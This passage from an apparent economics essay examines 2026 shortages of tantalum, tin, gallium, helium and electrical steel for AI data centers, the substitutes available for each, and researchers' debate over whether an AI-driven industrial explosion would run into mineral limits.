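| Dysprosium in magnets, 2010 to 2012 | About 3 years | 5.8-fold rise | Up to 50% less per magnet | Up to 0.4 |
| Palladium in capacitors, 1998 to 2000 | 2 years | 2.4-fold rise | 38% less per capacitor | 0.56 |

The calculations assume that price caused the whole change, and the palladium figure also assumes that capacitors still made with palladium contained as much of it as before. The copper figure covers a whole market, while the others cover single uses, which are easier to change. Even so, the strongest response took the least time. Capacitor makers were already producing nickel capacitors, which helped them more than an extra eight years helped copper users.

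### If research labor were abundant

All this evidence comes from economies with a limited number of researchers. Hassler and colleagues build that limit into their model, where faster progress in saving energy means slower progress elsewhere. If AI made research labor abundant, an economy could pursue both kinds of progress.

According to the model's formula, if ten times as many people worked on energy as in the earlier example, Aₑ would grow by 19 percent a year instead of 2.3 percent, and double in four years. But Aₑ never grew nearly that fast in the years the data cover. Aₑ measures what the whole economy gets out of its energy, so new designs raise it only when people build and use the equipment. The formula doesn't separate research from building and replacing equipment, and more researchers might speed up only the research.

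The rare-earth study has a similar ambiguity. Its model matches the number of patents only if inventors working on the same input hinder each other. The economists suggest that these inventors may be competing for scarce research resources, in which case more researchers would relieve the crowding. If instead the best ideas are running out, adding researchers would help much less.

British machine makers came closer to having abundant research in textiles. Textile inventions made up more than 11 percent of British patents between 1855 and 1883, and inventors began to respond to the cotton shortage in the first year of the American Civil War. In Hanlon's data, even this response had saved only a little cotton by the end of the decade, but the data can't be used to estimate what ten times as many inventors would have achieved.

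None of the studies varies the total amount of research. They measure how research shifts between inputs when prices change, and this shift matters most when there are too few researchers to work on every input. If there were enough researchers, they could look for substitutes for every important metal while it was still cheap. Manufacturers might still not use those substitutes, just as most magnet makers did not use the dysprosium-saving process until the price of dysprosium rose.

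## Where can the AI build-out replace its scarce materials?

In 2026, builders of AI data centers face shortages of several materials, most of which have substitutes already on sale. The substitutes have brought little relief so far because the factories that make them are often as busy as those that make the original materials. Some parts are in short supply even though none of their raw materials is scarce.

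### From the power line to the chip

Electricity reaches a data center at high voltage. A large transformer lowers the voltage, and smaller ones near the buildings lower it again. The core of a transformer is a stack of thin sheets of electrical steel, whose crystals are aligned so that it magnetizes easily in one direction. In the server racks, power supplies produce the low-voltage direct current that chips need, and the most compact ones use gallium nitride switches.

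A processor can suddenly draw more than a hundred amperes, faster than its power supply can respond. Capacitors near the chip, many of them made with tantalum, provide current until the power supply catches up. Tin solder joins these parts to the circuit board, and liquid flowing through copper or aluminum plates carries away the heat. For longer distances, indium phosphide lasers turn data into light, which travels through glass fibers with a little germanium in the core. Chip factories also need helium to cool silicon wafers during processing.

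| Material | Main producers | Supply in late 2026 | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tantalum | Congo, Rwanda and Nigeria (over 80% together) | Tight since a large mine closed | Ceramic or aluminum capacitors |
| Tin | China (about half) | Available but expensive | None for most joints; direct copper bonds in some chip packages |
| Indium | China, South Korea | Metal available, laser material short | None for most lasers |
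| Gallium | China (nearly all) | Scarce outside China | Silicon or silicon carbide chips |
| Germanium | China (70 to 83%) | Scarce outside China | Fiber with a core of pure silica |
| Helium | United States, Qatar | Qatar's 30% cut off | None; factories can capture and reuse it |
| Electrical steel | China, Japan, South Korea | Tight in the United States, adequate in South Korea | Amorphous metal, in smaller transformers |

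The Chinese shares of tin and germanium come from Global Times' *AI boom turns copper, aluminum and niche metals into 'compute metals'* (2026).

Gallium and germanium are the easiest of these to replace. Silicon switches, which were standard before gallium nitride, still work, but they waste more power and make the power supply bulkier. Fiber with a pure silica core can replace germanium-doped fiber and already carries data under the oceans, but it costs more. Indium phosphide lasers are harder to replace because silicon barely emits light. Even silicon optical chips need one, although a single laser can serve several channels, which is a form of thrifting.

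### What drove prices up?

In the first half of 2026, the price of tin rose by 40 percent, indium by 60 percent and tantalum by 158 percent. TrendForce's *“Compute Metals” Skyrocket in Price* (2026) attributes these figures to the China Nonferrous Metals Industry Association, a trade body. An association official told Global Times that supply was restrained while demand kept growing, but didn't say how much each contributed to the increases.

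The price of tantalum rose from around 2,600 yuan a kilogram at the end of 2025 to 7,300 at the end of March, then slipped to 6,900 by the end of June, according to Yicai Global's *AI Demand, African Supply Disruptions Send Tantalum Prices Higher*. The whole increase came in the three months when landslides shut the Rubaya mine in eastern Congo, which had supplied about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. War made the loss worse because M23, the rebel group that controlled the mine, avoided using modern machinery there for fear of government airstrikes, as SMM's *Supply Contraction Drives Up Tantalum Ore Prices* reported in March.

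The constant-elasticity formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the price rise the closure could explain. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.17, losing 15 percent of supply multiplies the price by 0.85^(−1/0.17), or about 2.6, which is the entire rise. If the elasticity is 0.45, as estimated for cobalt, the price rises by only 44 percent, and demand would have had to grow by about 30 percent in six months to explain the rest. Such rapid growth is implausible, because capacitors of every kind use only about a third of all tantalum, and AI servers use only some of those capacitors. The closure was probably the largest cause, but AI demand had already tightened the market, and buyers rushing to secure ore would have added to the rise.

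AI's part in the other two increases is even less certain. An AI server contains more than three times as much tin as an ordinary one, but tin rose along with copper and aluminum, which suggests some shared causes. China has required export licenses for indium since February 2025. At a January 2026 meeting described by the MMTA (2026), a trade association for minor metals, traders discussed tariffs and government stockpiles, mainly for indium and tungsten. Expectations of tariffs or stockpiling can raise a metal's price before anyone uses more of it.

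Tungsten's price rose sixfold in 2025 and early 2026, according to the IEA, although the metal is still used mainly in cutting and drilling tools. A metal can thus become far more expensive without AI being its main customer. There is little direct evidence of speculation. SMM's *Spot prices of tantalum, tin and Pr-Nd rise* describes investors' money flowing into minor metals in May, but those investors were buying shares in metal companies rather than the metals.

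### Shortages of ore, refining and parts

A material can be scarce because miners dig up too little ore, refiners purify too little of it, or factories make too few parts. Switching to a different material relieves a shortage of ore, but it relieves the other two shortages only if other factories can process the substitute and have spare capacity.

Bauxite, the ore of aluminum, contains far more gallium than anyone extracts, so gallium supply is not limited by a lack of ore. The plants that process bauxite recover gallium as a by-product. Indium and much of the world's germanium are likewise by-products of zinc smelting.

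By-product metals bring in too little money to change how much ore miners dig. The world refines very roughly 1,000 tonnes of indium and 14 million tonnes of zinc a year, or about 70 grams of indium for each tonne of zinc. In May the price agency Argus put indium at around $670 a kilogram, so those 70 grams were worth less than $50, while a tonne of zinc sells for around $3,000. Even if the price of indium doubled again, nobody would open a zinc mine to get it. Smelters can add equipment to recover metal they now discard, but once they recover most of what passes through, they can add little more supply.

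Smelters outside China are also struggling. Mines normally pay smelters a fee to process their ore, but the IEA reports that the benchmark fee for copper fell to zero in 2026 and that fees for zinc turned negative. If smelters close, their countries lose a source of by-product metals, however much ore there is. Purifying gallium for chips is another bottleneck, since it depends on only one or two suppliers of specialized equipment outside China.

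Export controls have had a similar effect to a refining shortage. In early 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. China banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, suspended the ban in November 2025, and has since extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). An American chip designer considering a return to silicon switches faces the same gamble that motor makers did with dysprosium, because the change is worthwhile only if the shortage returns.

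Laser makers mainly lack indium phosphide wafers and the equipment to turn them into lasers. Each laser contains only a speck of indium, while flat screens use much more of the metal. Ceramic capacitors are in short supply even though their main ingredients, nickel and barium titanate, are not. DIGITIMES's *AI server demand drives sharp price gains in high-end MLCCs* (2026) reported in June that prices of the best types were rising steeply and that the pressure could last for years.

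### Replacing tantalum capacitors

Several times in 2026, a leading Chinese maker of AI servers had machines waiting on its production line for a few tantalum capacitors. In one case, several hundred servers lacked only these parts. The company's supply manager described the delays in the Economic Observer's *万亿算力，被一颗钽电容卡住* (2026). An ordinary server uses a few dozen tantalum capacitors, but the most common AI servers use two to three thousand.

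A full set of capacitors usually accounts for less than 1 percent of the cost of a server's parts, but one failed capacitor can stop the whole server from starting. Once engineers have designed a circuit board, the elasticity of substitution between its capacitors and its other parts is close to zero, so a second processor can't make up for a missing capacitor. The manufacturer also can't easily store spares of every type, because capacitors with slightly different voltage, capacitance or resistance aren't interchangeable.

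Ceramic and aluminum capacitors have been in production for decades, and servers already contain both. Replacing tantalum capacitors with them requires a redesigned circuit board but no new science. Ceramic capacitors lose much of their capacitance when a steady voltage is applied. If a 47-microfarad ceramic capacitor keeps half its rated value, it takes 20 of them to replace one 470-microfarad tantalum capacitor. Aluminum capacitors can store enough charge but are usually bulkier, and space near a processor is scarce.

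Nvidia releases a new generation of AI processors about once a year. Its customers could probably redesign some of their boards on that schedule, using fewer tantalum capacitors each time. They would then need a supplier of substitutes. *AI server boom reshapes MLCC pricing as capacity shifts upmarket* (Yu, 2026) reports that makers of ceramic capacitors have already moved capacity to AI servers. Aluminum capacitors became more expensive too, partly because of the cost of aluminum foil, according to *AI demand, aluminium foil costs trigger rare capacitor price rises* (Wang, 2026).

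The other way out is to buy tantalum capacitors from new makers, which is also slow. The Economic Observer gives these times:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Delivery from an established maker | 40 to 52 weeks |
| Building a new production line | 18 to 24 months |
| Approval by a server maker | 1 to 2 years |

The new maker can start large deliveries after about two years if it can get approval with capacitors from an existing line while it builds the new one, or after two and a half to four years if it has to finish building first. One Chinese company needed 14 to 18 months to go from its first samples to small deliveries. Its customers ran the capacitors in real AI servers day and night for months, and a few odd results in a batch were enough for them to halt the approval. Chinese suppliers don't expect to deliver in large quantities until late 2027 or 2028.

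These suppliers could still lack material. Capacitors for AI servers need an exceptionally fine and pure tantalum powder, much of which Chinese makers import. Reopening Rubaya would increase the supply of ore, but it would not add capacity to make powder or capacitors. Switching to ceramic capacitors would avoid the need for both ore and powder, but the pace of the switch would depend on how quickly ceramic capacitor makers can expand.

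### Replacing electrical steel

Transformers are the slowest part of a data center to obtain. A Wood Mackenzie survey in the second quarter of 2025 found that power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to deliver, and the type that connects power plants to the grid took 144 weeks (赵, 2026, *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*). The price of electrical steel had nearly doubled since 2020, and only one company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes it in the United States.

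Amorphous metal can replace electrical steel in some transformers. To make amorphous metal, workers pour molten iron, boron and silicon onto a spinning wheel, where the mixture cools so fast that it forms a thin ribbon without crystals. The ribbon wastes much less energy than electrical steel when its magnetization reverses. Power companies have used transformers with amorphous cores since the 1980s, but industry analyses cited in E&E News' *Meet the metal that could transform the grid* suggest that 95 percent of American transformer cores are still made of electrical steel.

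The voltage of a transformer winding follows the relation

V = 4.44 × f × N × B × A

where f is the frequency of the current, N the number of turns in the winding, B the peak strength of the magnetic field in the core, and A the core's cross-section. Designers typically run electrical steel at about 1.7 tesla and amorphous metal at about 1.3. With the same winding, an amorphous core therefore needs a cross-section about 30 percent larger, and each turn of copper or aluminum around it has to be longer. The ribbon is also brittle and hard to build into very large cores. It suits the small transformers beside a building better than the large one that connects the site to the grid.

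In December 2022 the US Department of Energy proposed efficiency standards for smaller transformers that manufacturers could meet mainly by using amorphous metal. Marketplace's *Electrical grid transformers could be more efficient with different steel* (2024) describes objections from some power companies and steel plants. The final standards of April 2024 let manufacturers keep using electrical steel in most of these transformers and gave them until 2029 to comply. By August 2026 the department was reconsidering even those standards, according to McCormick's *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential* (2026).

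A general switch would need new plants to cast the ribbon, new machines to cut and heat the cores, and new transformer designs. The government allowed five years for a partial change, with a material that had been on sale for four decades. Uncertainty about the rules must also discourage anyone from building a ribbon plant.

The change might not shorten the wait for transformers anyway. 홍 (2026), in *변압기 호황, 철심 공장까지 바꿨다*, reports that two large South Korean manufacturers, HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung, say they have enough of the steel. Hyosung's difficulty is delivering so many orders on time. American writers, however, tend to see the steel as a bottleneck. Alimento (2026), in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain*, calls it one of the main ones, and the company founder Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid*, writes that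 the mills are at capacity.

Both accounts can be right, because American factories depend on one domestic steel producer and pay tariffs on imports, while Korean factories have a large producer, POSCO, nearby. Since the United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers, limits at foreign factories affect data centers more than limits at the American mill. HD Hyundai automated the stacking and moving of cores and raised its capacity by less than 6 percent, from 360 to 380 transformers a year. American demand for power transformers had been growing by about 14 percent a year since 2019.

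Hitachi plans to double its American output of small and medium-sized power transformers with a plant in Mississippi (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). Much of the new North American transformer capacity should start up around 2028. Standard designs could help sooner, because manufacturers now build most large transformers to order and one often can't replace another.

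Redesign could save far more steel, because the voltage formula allows a smaller core at a higher frequency. Solid-state transformers use power chips to raise the frequency from 60 hertz to perhaps 10,000. The ferrite cores suited to that frequency work at only about 0.3 tesla, but their cross-section can still be almost 30 times smaller. Several companies are developing these transformers for data centers. They would replace electrical steel with power chips, and *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) reports that power-chip makers were also raising prices in 2026.

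### Outbidding other users

AI companies can get scarce parts without any substitute by paying more than other buyers. If a part makes up a share s of a product's cost and its price is multiplied by m, the product's cost rises by

s × (m − 1)

If capacitors become five times as expensive, a server in which they were 1 percent of the cost will cost 4 percent more to make. A cheap gadget in which they were 10 percent of the cost will cost 40 percent more, and its maker may have to stop producing it.

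AI companies also have reason to pay more for scarce parts because delays lose them income. Suppose a server costs $300,000, including $3,000 for tantalum capacitors, and has to earn back its cost in three years. Each month of delay loses about $8,300 of income, so the buyer could pay almost four times the usual price for the capacitors to avoid a one-month wait. If each of 3,000 capacitors contained a tenth of a gram of tantalum, the rise in the metal's price in the first half of 2026 would have added only about $190 to the cost of the server.

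The largest cloud companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, often bypass server makers and sign long-term contracts with capacitor makers. Supply-chain sources told the Economic Observer that these contracts cover more than 70 percent of high-end capacity, which helps explain why a Chinese server maker can run short while American data centers keep growing. The same competition is starting for transformers. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University expects manufacturers to deliver first to whoever pays the highest premium, and doubts that small utilities can match what data centers pay (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). His study found that the United States could be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high, but would have enough if demand grows modestly.

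When AI companies outbid other buyers for a material, they shift the shortage to those buyers, so outbidding works best while AI uses a small share of the supply. Suppose AI uses 5 percent of a material, its use doubles every year, and total supply stays fixed. Everyone else would have to use about 5 percent less after one year and 16 percent less after two. If their price elasticity of demand is 0.1, the price would rise to 1.7 times its starting level after one year and 5.6 times after two. AI would need the entire supply after a little more than four years. If it started at 20 percent, that would take less than two and a half years.

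Tantalum still seems some way from the limit. A manager at a large producer of tantalum powder told the Economic Observer that AI customers did not yet account for an especially large share of its orders, though their orders were growing much faster than the rest. High-end capacitor lines are closer to the limit, so production capacity is again more of a constraint than the supply of metal.

Chipmakers have so far got through the helium shortage mostly by finding other suppliers and using their stocks. The war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and cut off Qatar, the source of about 30 percent of the world's helium. In 2025, Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July 2026, the United States had become the main helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan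 (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan said that neon could replace helium in some uses but might cost 10,000 times as much. Factories and hospitals can instead modify equipment to capture and reuse helium. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes had not heard of any company closing a plant for lack of helium. Chipmakers can pay more for helium than sellers of party balloons can, but they can't buy it if a government forbids the sale. China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10. The United States can no longer draw on its federal helium reserve, which it sold in 2024.

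## Why do some researchers expect advanced AI to escape mineral limits?

The shortages of 2026 affect an AI industry that still depends on human workers and existing mines. Some researchers expect an industrial explosion once AI and robots can do all human work. Physical production would then grow very fast, because AI and robots could build more factories and robots. Such an economy would soon need many times today's supply of metals, but these researchers doubt that mineral limits would stop its growth.

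Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy using today's physical technology could double its number of robots in about a year, compared with six years for the last doubling. They think the doubling time could eventually shrink to days or weeks.

The researchers discuss raw materials mainly in a footnote. They accept that resources might be a bottleneck and want more research on the question, but they guess that resources won't be one. They argue that resource limits never capped the growth of total output in the past, because people used materials more efficiently, switched to other materials, or got better at mining. They see no reason for this to change just as robots overtake human workers.

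These researchers also argue that the human body does everything they want from a humanoid robot, and it consists mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Robots could in principle be made mostly of common elements too, so energy would limit their number before materials did. By their calculation, 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could run 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each.

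That number shows how much the argument relies on substitution. If each robot contained one kilogram of copper, together they would need 100 billion tonnes. Estimates of all the copper in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, are around 5 to 6 billion tonnes, so the robots would have to contain almost no copper.

This argument, like Goeller and Weinberg's from the 1970s, is about where technology could end up. The human body proves that a capable machine can be made of common elements, but it doesn't provide a design that a factory could build. Commenting on a forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader added that animals grow quickly because they eat molecules that other organisms have already made. A robot would have the same advantage if it could find finished parts in its surroundings. One of the post's authors replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight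 and still doubles within days, though duckweed, unlike robots, can grow without anyone smelting steel. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that resources could still be a bottleneck before technology reaches that point.

### A century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This is a reason to think that substitutes for scarce minerals would arrive quickly.

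Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because models become about 10 times as efficient to run and companies increase computing power about 2.5-fold. Progress would rise much less than effort, since discoveries get harder to make and researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Allowing for both, they calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI's effort grows fivefold a year after it matches that of humans, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

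They also point out that the century's worth of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply most of it even if medicine hardly advanced. This supports their overall claim but makes it less useful for predicting shortages, because a motor maker short of magnets gains little from better mathematics. However, they expect simulations to replace some experiments in materials science, which would help more directly.

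MacAskill and Moorhouse write that humanity has used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, carbon, aluminum and silicon. This is clearly true of iron, aluminum and silicon, but people have already mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, roughly an eighth of the likely total.

They add that cases of people using up all the reserves of a valuable mineral are hard to find. But reserves are only the part of a known deposit that can be mined at a profit today. When a mineral becomes scarce, its price rises, so poorer ore becomes profitable to mine and some buyers stop buying it. Reserves would therefore rarely run out even if shortages often did serious harm.

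### What poorer ore would cost

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant maker Coefficient Giving, has made much more detailed estimates. The first part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) holds technology fixed, except that robots and computers replace all workers. It uses American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. If the economy reinvested everything it made, and factories ran day and night as in a wartime emergency, output would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year. The doubling time follows from

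doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate

which gives about 10.6 months.

Growth would force miners to use poorer ore. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so Binder assumes that doubling the size of the economy would require mining about as much copper as has ever been mined. When ore contains half as much copper, miners must dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so they need about twice as much equipment.

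| Size of the economy | Copper content of the poorest ore needed | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% (average) | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

These increases would hardly slow economic growth. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc all needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.780. For all metals together, Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the growth rate would fall by about 0.02, which would lengthen the doubling time by about eight days. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, according to the same paper.

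Running short of oil would matter much more. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power with batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would cut the growth rate to 0.45 and lengthen the doubling time to a year and a half.

The estimate for metals may even be too pessimistic, because it assumes that factories keep using the same materials. Aluminum is far more abundant than copper and can replace it in most electrical uses, which limits how expensive copper can become in those uses. But some metals would become much harder to mine than copper. In an economy ten times as large, nickel would need four times as much mining capital per tonne, and dysprosium seven times. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as they wanted and store or discard the rest.

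The copper figure for the tenfold economy is also shaky. Below a copper content of about 0.1 percent, most copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that the calculation probably stops being valid as miners approach that level.

If copper use grew in proportion to the economy, an economy five times today's size would need 3.2 billion tonnes beyond what people have already mined. Geologists have identified only about 2.1 billion tonnes, so someone would have to find the rest, or the economy would have to use less copper per unit of output. An economy ten times today's size would need 7.2 billion tonnes, more than the estimated total in the ground, so it would have to substitute other materials for some of the copper.

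The tables also don't list separately the metals most likely to run short. They treat copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining as one industry and have no entry for gallium or indium. The calculation assumes that an industry can always produce more if it gets more capital, which is reasonable for copper but not for by-product metals like gallium and indium.

A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The depletion figures likewise show that poor ore need not stop growth, but not that enough mines would open in time.

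### Solar panels designed for fast copying

In the fourth part of the series, Binder no longer holds technology fixed and asks how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself. The design uses known physical methods but allows for decades of engineering advances.

The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are made of perovskites, crystals that work in films half a micrometer thick. The panel needs to last only one year, compared with 25 for today's panels, which saves most of the material. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. After including factories and production delays, Binder calculates that the system could double in as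 little as 16 days.

The table compares the amount of each material needed with known reserves, in millions of tonnes. The first column of amounts is for 18 terawatts, about as much power as the world uses now. The last column is reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1,000 terawatts | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
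| Cesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 or less | About 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | About 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | About 480 terawatts |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88 | 884 | 980 | About 1,100 terawatts |

If power use kept doubling from today's level, cesium and iodine reserves would run out within two doublings, which could take about a month at the fastest rate. Binder proposes getting iodine from seawater, at a higher cost, and thinks cesium-free designs should be possible. Such designs are plausible, since early perovskite cells contained no cesium. But researchers later added it partly to make the cells more stable, so removing it could shorten a panel's life.

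Binder expects copper to become a limit only when panels cover most of the world's land, at close to 6,000 terawatts. By the figures in the table, copper reserves would run out at less than a fifth of that. Binder is right only if miners can also extract most of the copper in deposits that are unprofitable or undiscovered today.

Since the panels last one year, an 18-terawatt system would need replacing every year, and without recycling, iodine reserves could supply it for only about four years. Current output is a tighter limit. The world produces a little over 30,000 tonnes of iodine a year, so the first 18 terawatts would use about fifty years of production.

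Several parts of the design are unproven. No one has yet deployed this type of perovskite cell on a large scale. The battery's catalyst must last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. The design is still good evidence that minerals don't rule out a much larger energy system. For it to help with an early shortage, AI would have to compress decades of engineering into a few years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

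### Why would a bottleneck matter now?

The most direct debate about minerals took place in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*. A reader objected that a shortage of good land had held back population and output for most of history, and that people would probably have multiplied much faster with unlimited land. The reader accepted that resources had never put a hard cap on total output, but added that nothing else had either, since output is still growing.

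Davidson replied that for the past few hundred years society has spent only a minority of its income on raw materials. If they had been a hard limit, nearly all spending would have gone toward getting more of them. Davidson argued that skeptics should therefore explain why a bottleneck would appear during explosive growth when it hadn't before. The faster growth would come from more labor and capital, which people could use to gather resources. Davidson agreed that raw materials are hard to replace with other inputs, in effect putting the elasticity of substitution below one, but expected society to spend some of its extra output on obtaining more.

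The reader answered that the historical record is too short to settle the matter. Output has grown by four or five factors of ten in the past 10,000 years, with a little over half of those coming since the Industrial Revolution. The reader would be surprised by a resource bottleneck within the next factor of ten of growth. The reader thought a bottleneck within the next three was less likely than not, but would not be greatly surprised by one.

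A simple formula gives similar results. If today is equally likely to fall at any point along the whole path of growth, then

chance of reaching the limit = n / (N + n)

where N is the number of factors of ten so far and n the number still to come. With N at 4.5, the chance is 18 percent for the next factor of ten and 40 percent for the next three. Counting only growth since the Industrial Revolution, with N at about 2.5, raises these to 29 and 55 percent. The formula ignores everything known about minerals, so it only shows how little the record of past growth can prove by itself.

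Skeptics also answer Davidson's challenge by arguing that the speed of growth matters. In the past, miners and inventors had decades to respond to each doubling of demand. Over sixteen years, the average time from discovering a deposit to mining it, an economy that grows by 3 percent a year becomes 60 percent larger, while one that doubles every year becomes about 65,000 times as large.

When another reader pointed out that mines take time to open, a co-author replied that a three-year build time doesn't limit the economy to doubling every three years. Builders could start enough mines to multiply capacity by eight in each three-year cycle, keeping up with robots that double every year, because mines cost much less than the rest of industry's equipment. The reply works if builders already know where the ore is and plan three years ahead, but not if exploration and permits still take more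 than ten years, because nobody could start thousands of times as many mines as they currently need.

Metals haven't capped recent growth in rich countries, but much of that growth has come from services, which use little metal. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and basic metals almost 7 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Past growth is therefore weaker evidence about an economy that builds so much more machinery.

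### Enough ore, but not next year

Even if resources never limit total output, they can hold back one industry for years. American rubber consumption fell by half in 1942, but the shortage was not visible in the country's total output, which grew rapidly that year because factories were making so many other things.

Copper, for example, could run short while plenty of ore remained in the ground. If the automated part of the economy started with 8 million tonnes of copper in its machines and buildings, 1 percent of all the copper in use, and doubled every year, it would have to add 8 million tonnes in the first year, 16 million in the second and 32 million in the third. The world's mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, so the third year's demand would exceed their entire current output. Yet the copper added over all three years would be less than 6 percent of today's reserves.

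The owners of advanced AI could respond to a shortage by outbidding other buyers, collecting scrap and using aluminum in new power lines. Growth might slow but not stop. They would have to wait for new mines or factories if a part had no ready substitute.

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* noted that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, so better-directed workers couldn't get much more from them. Making many more finished goods from the same metal would require new product designs and different equipment. The reader thought switching from making cars to making robots would be easier, because a robot needs much less material.

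Binder accepts that the early years would bring shortages. Investors would compete for machinery, the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and the machine tools needed to build robots would be scarce. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, likewise expect electrical equipment and mineral processing capacity to be among the main constraints on AI data centers.

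A delay of a few years could matter even if the economy later grew a thousandfold. Davidson and Hadshar care about the speed of an industrial explosion partly because the leading country could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. Binder calculates that if output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. By that reasoning, a shortage that held up one country for two years could determine which of them led.

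### Few estimates for specific technologies

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, argues that the whole discussion has a gap in its evidence. Researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how hard it would be to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI suggests defining a technology precisely, specifying the number of AI workers and the equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. It could think of only one public example of this approach, Binder's solar design.

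For minerals, such an estimate might concern a magnet without rare earths that matches a neodymium magnet's strength at 150°C. It would have to include how many candidates AI could screen by simulation, how many would still have to be made and tested, and how long each test would take. Binder specifies the technology in great detail but takes the decades of engineering as given, without estimating how quickly AI could do that work.

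Epoch AI argues that engineers can sometimes foresee a technology long before anyone builds it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel. He was right, but the first rocket didn't reach space until 41 years later.

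## How much of the delay would faster research remove?

Replacing a scarce material takes several steps, and research is only one of them. If each step starts when the one before it ends, then

total delay = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

where each t is the time a step takes today and each s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a substitution takes ten years and research takes four of them, or 40 percent. Even if research took no time at all, the other steps would still take six years.

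| Speed of research | Other steps unchanged | Other steps twice as fast | Other steps ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 years | 7 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 times | 6.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 times | 6.04 | 3.04 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |

Making research ten times as fast saves 3.6 years, and making it infinitely fast saves only another 0.4. After the first tenfold gain, speeding up testing and construction would save much more time than speeding up research further. In practice some steps overlap, as when a company starts building before its tests are finished. The total delay is then shorter than the sum of the steps, and speeding up a step that runs alongside a slower one saves no time.

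Delay is especially harmful in a boom. If demand for a material doubles every year, it grows eightfold during a three-year switch (2³ = 8), so a factory sized for initial demand could supply only an eighth of what buyers wanted when it opened. At 20 percent annual growth, demand rises only 1.7-fold in three years. With yearly doubling, demand would grow 64-fold over six years and 1,024-fold over ten. No industry could grow that much without the material, so these figures measure the growth that a shortage would prevent. Cutting a ten-year delay to six would therefore help a great deal, though six years would still be far too long for such a boom.

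### Ammonia, where research took most of the time

In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of nitrogen fertilizer. Most of it came from sodium nitrate deposits in Chile, and estimates of how long these would last ranged from twenty years to more than a century. Air is mostly nitrogen, but most crops can use it only after it is combined with another element. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) describes how chemists learned to do this.

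Two methods of fixing nitrogen reached full-scale production in 1907. A Norwegian factory passed air through giant electric arcs, and an Italian one heated calcium carbide in nitrogen to make a fertilizer called cyanamide. Both used a lot of electricity, so companies built most of the plants near waterfalls or cheap coal.

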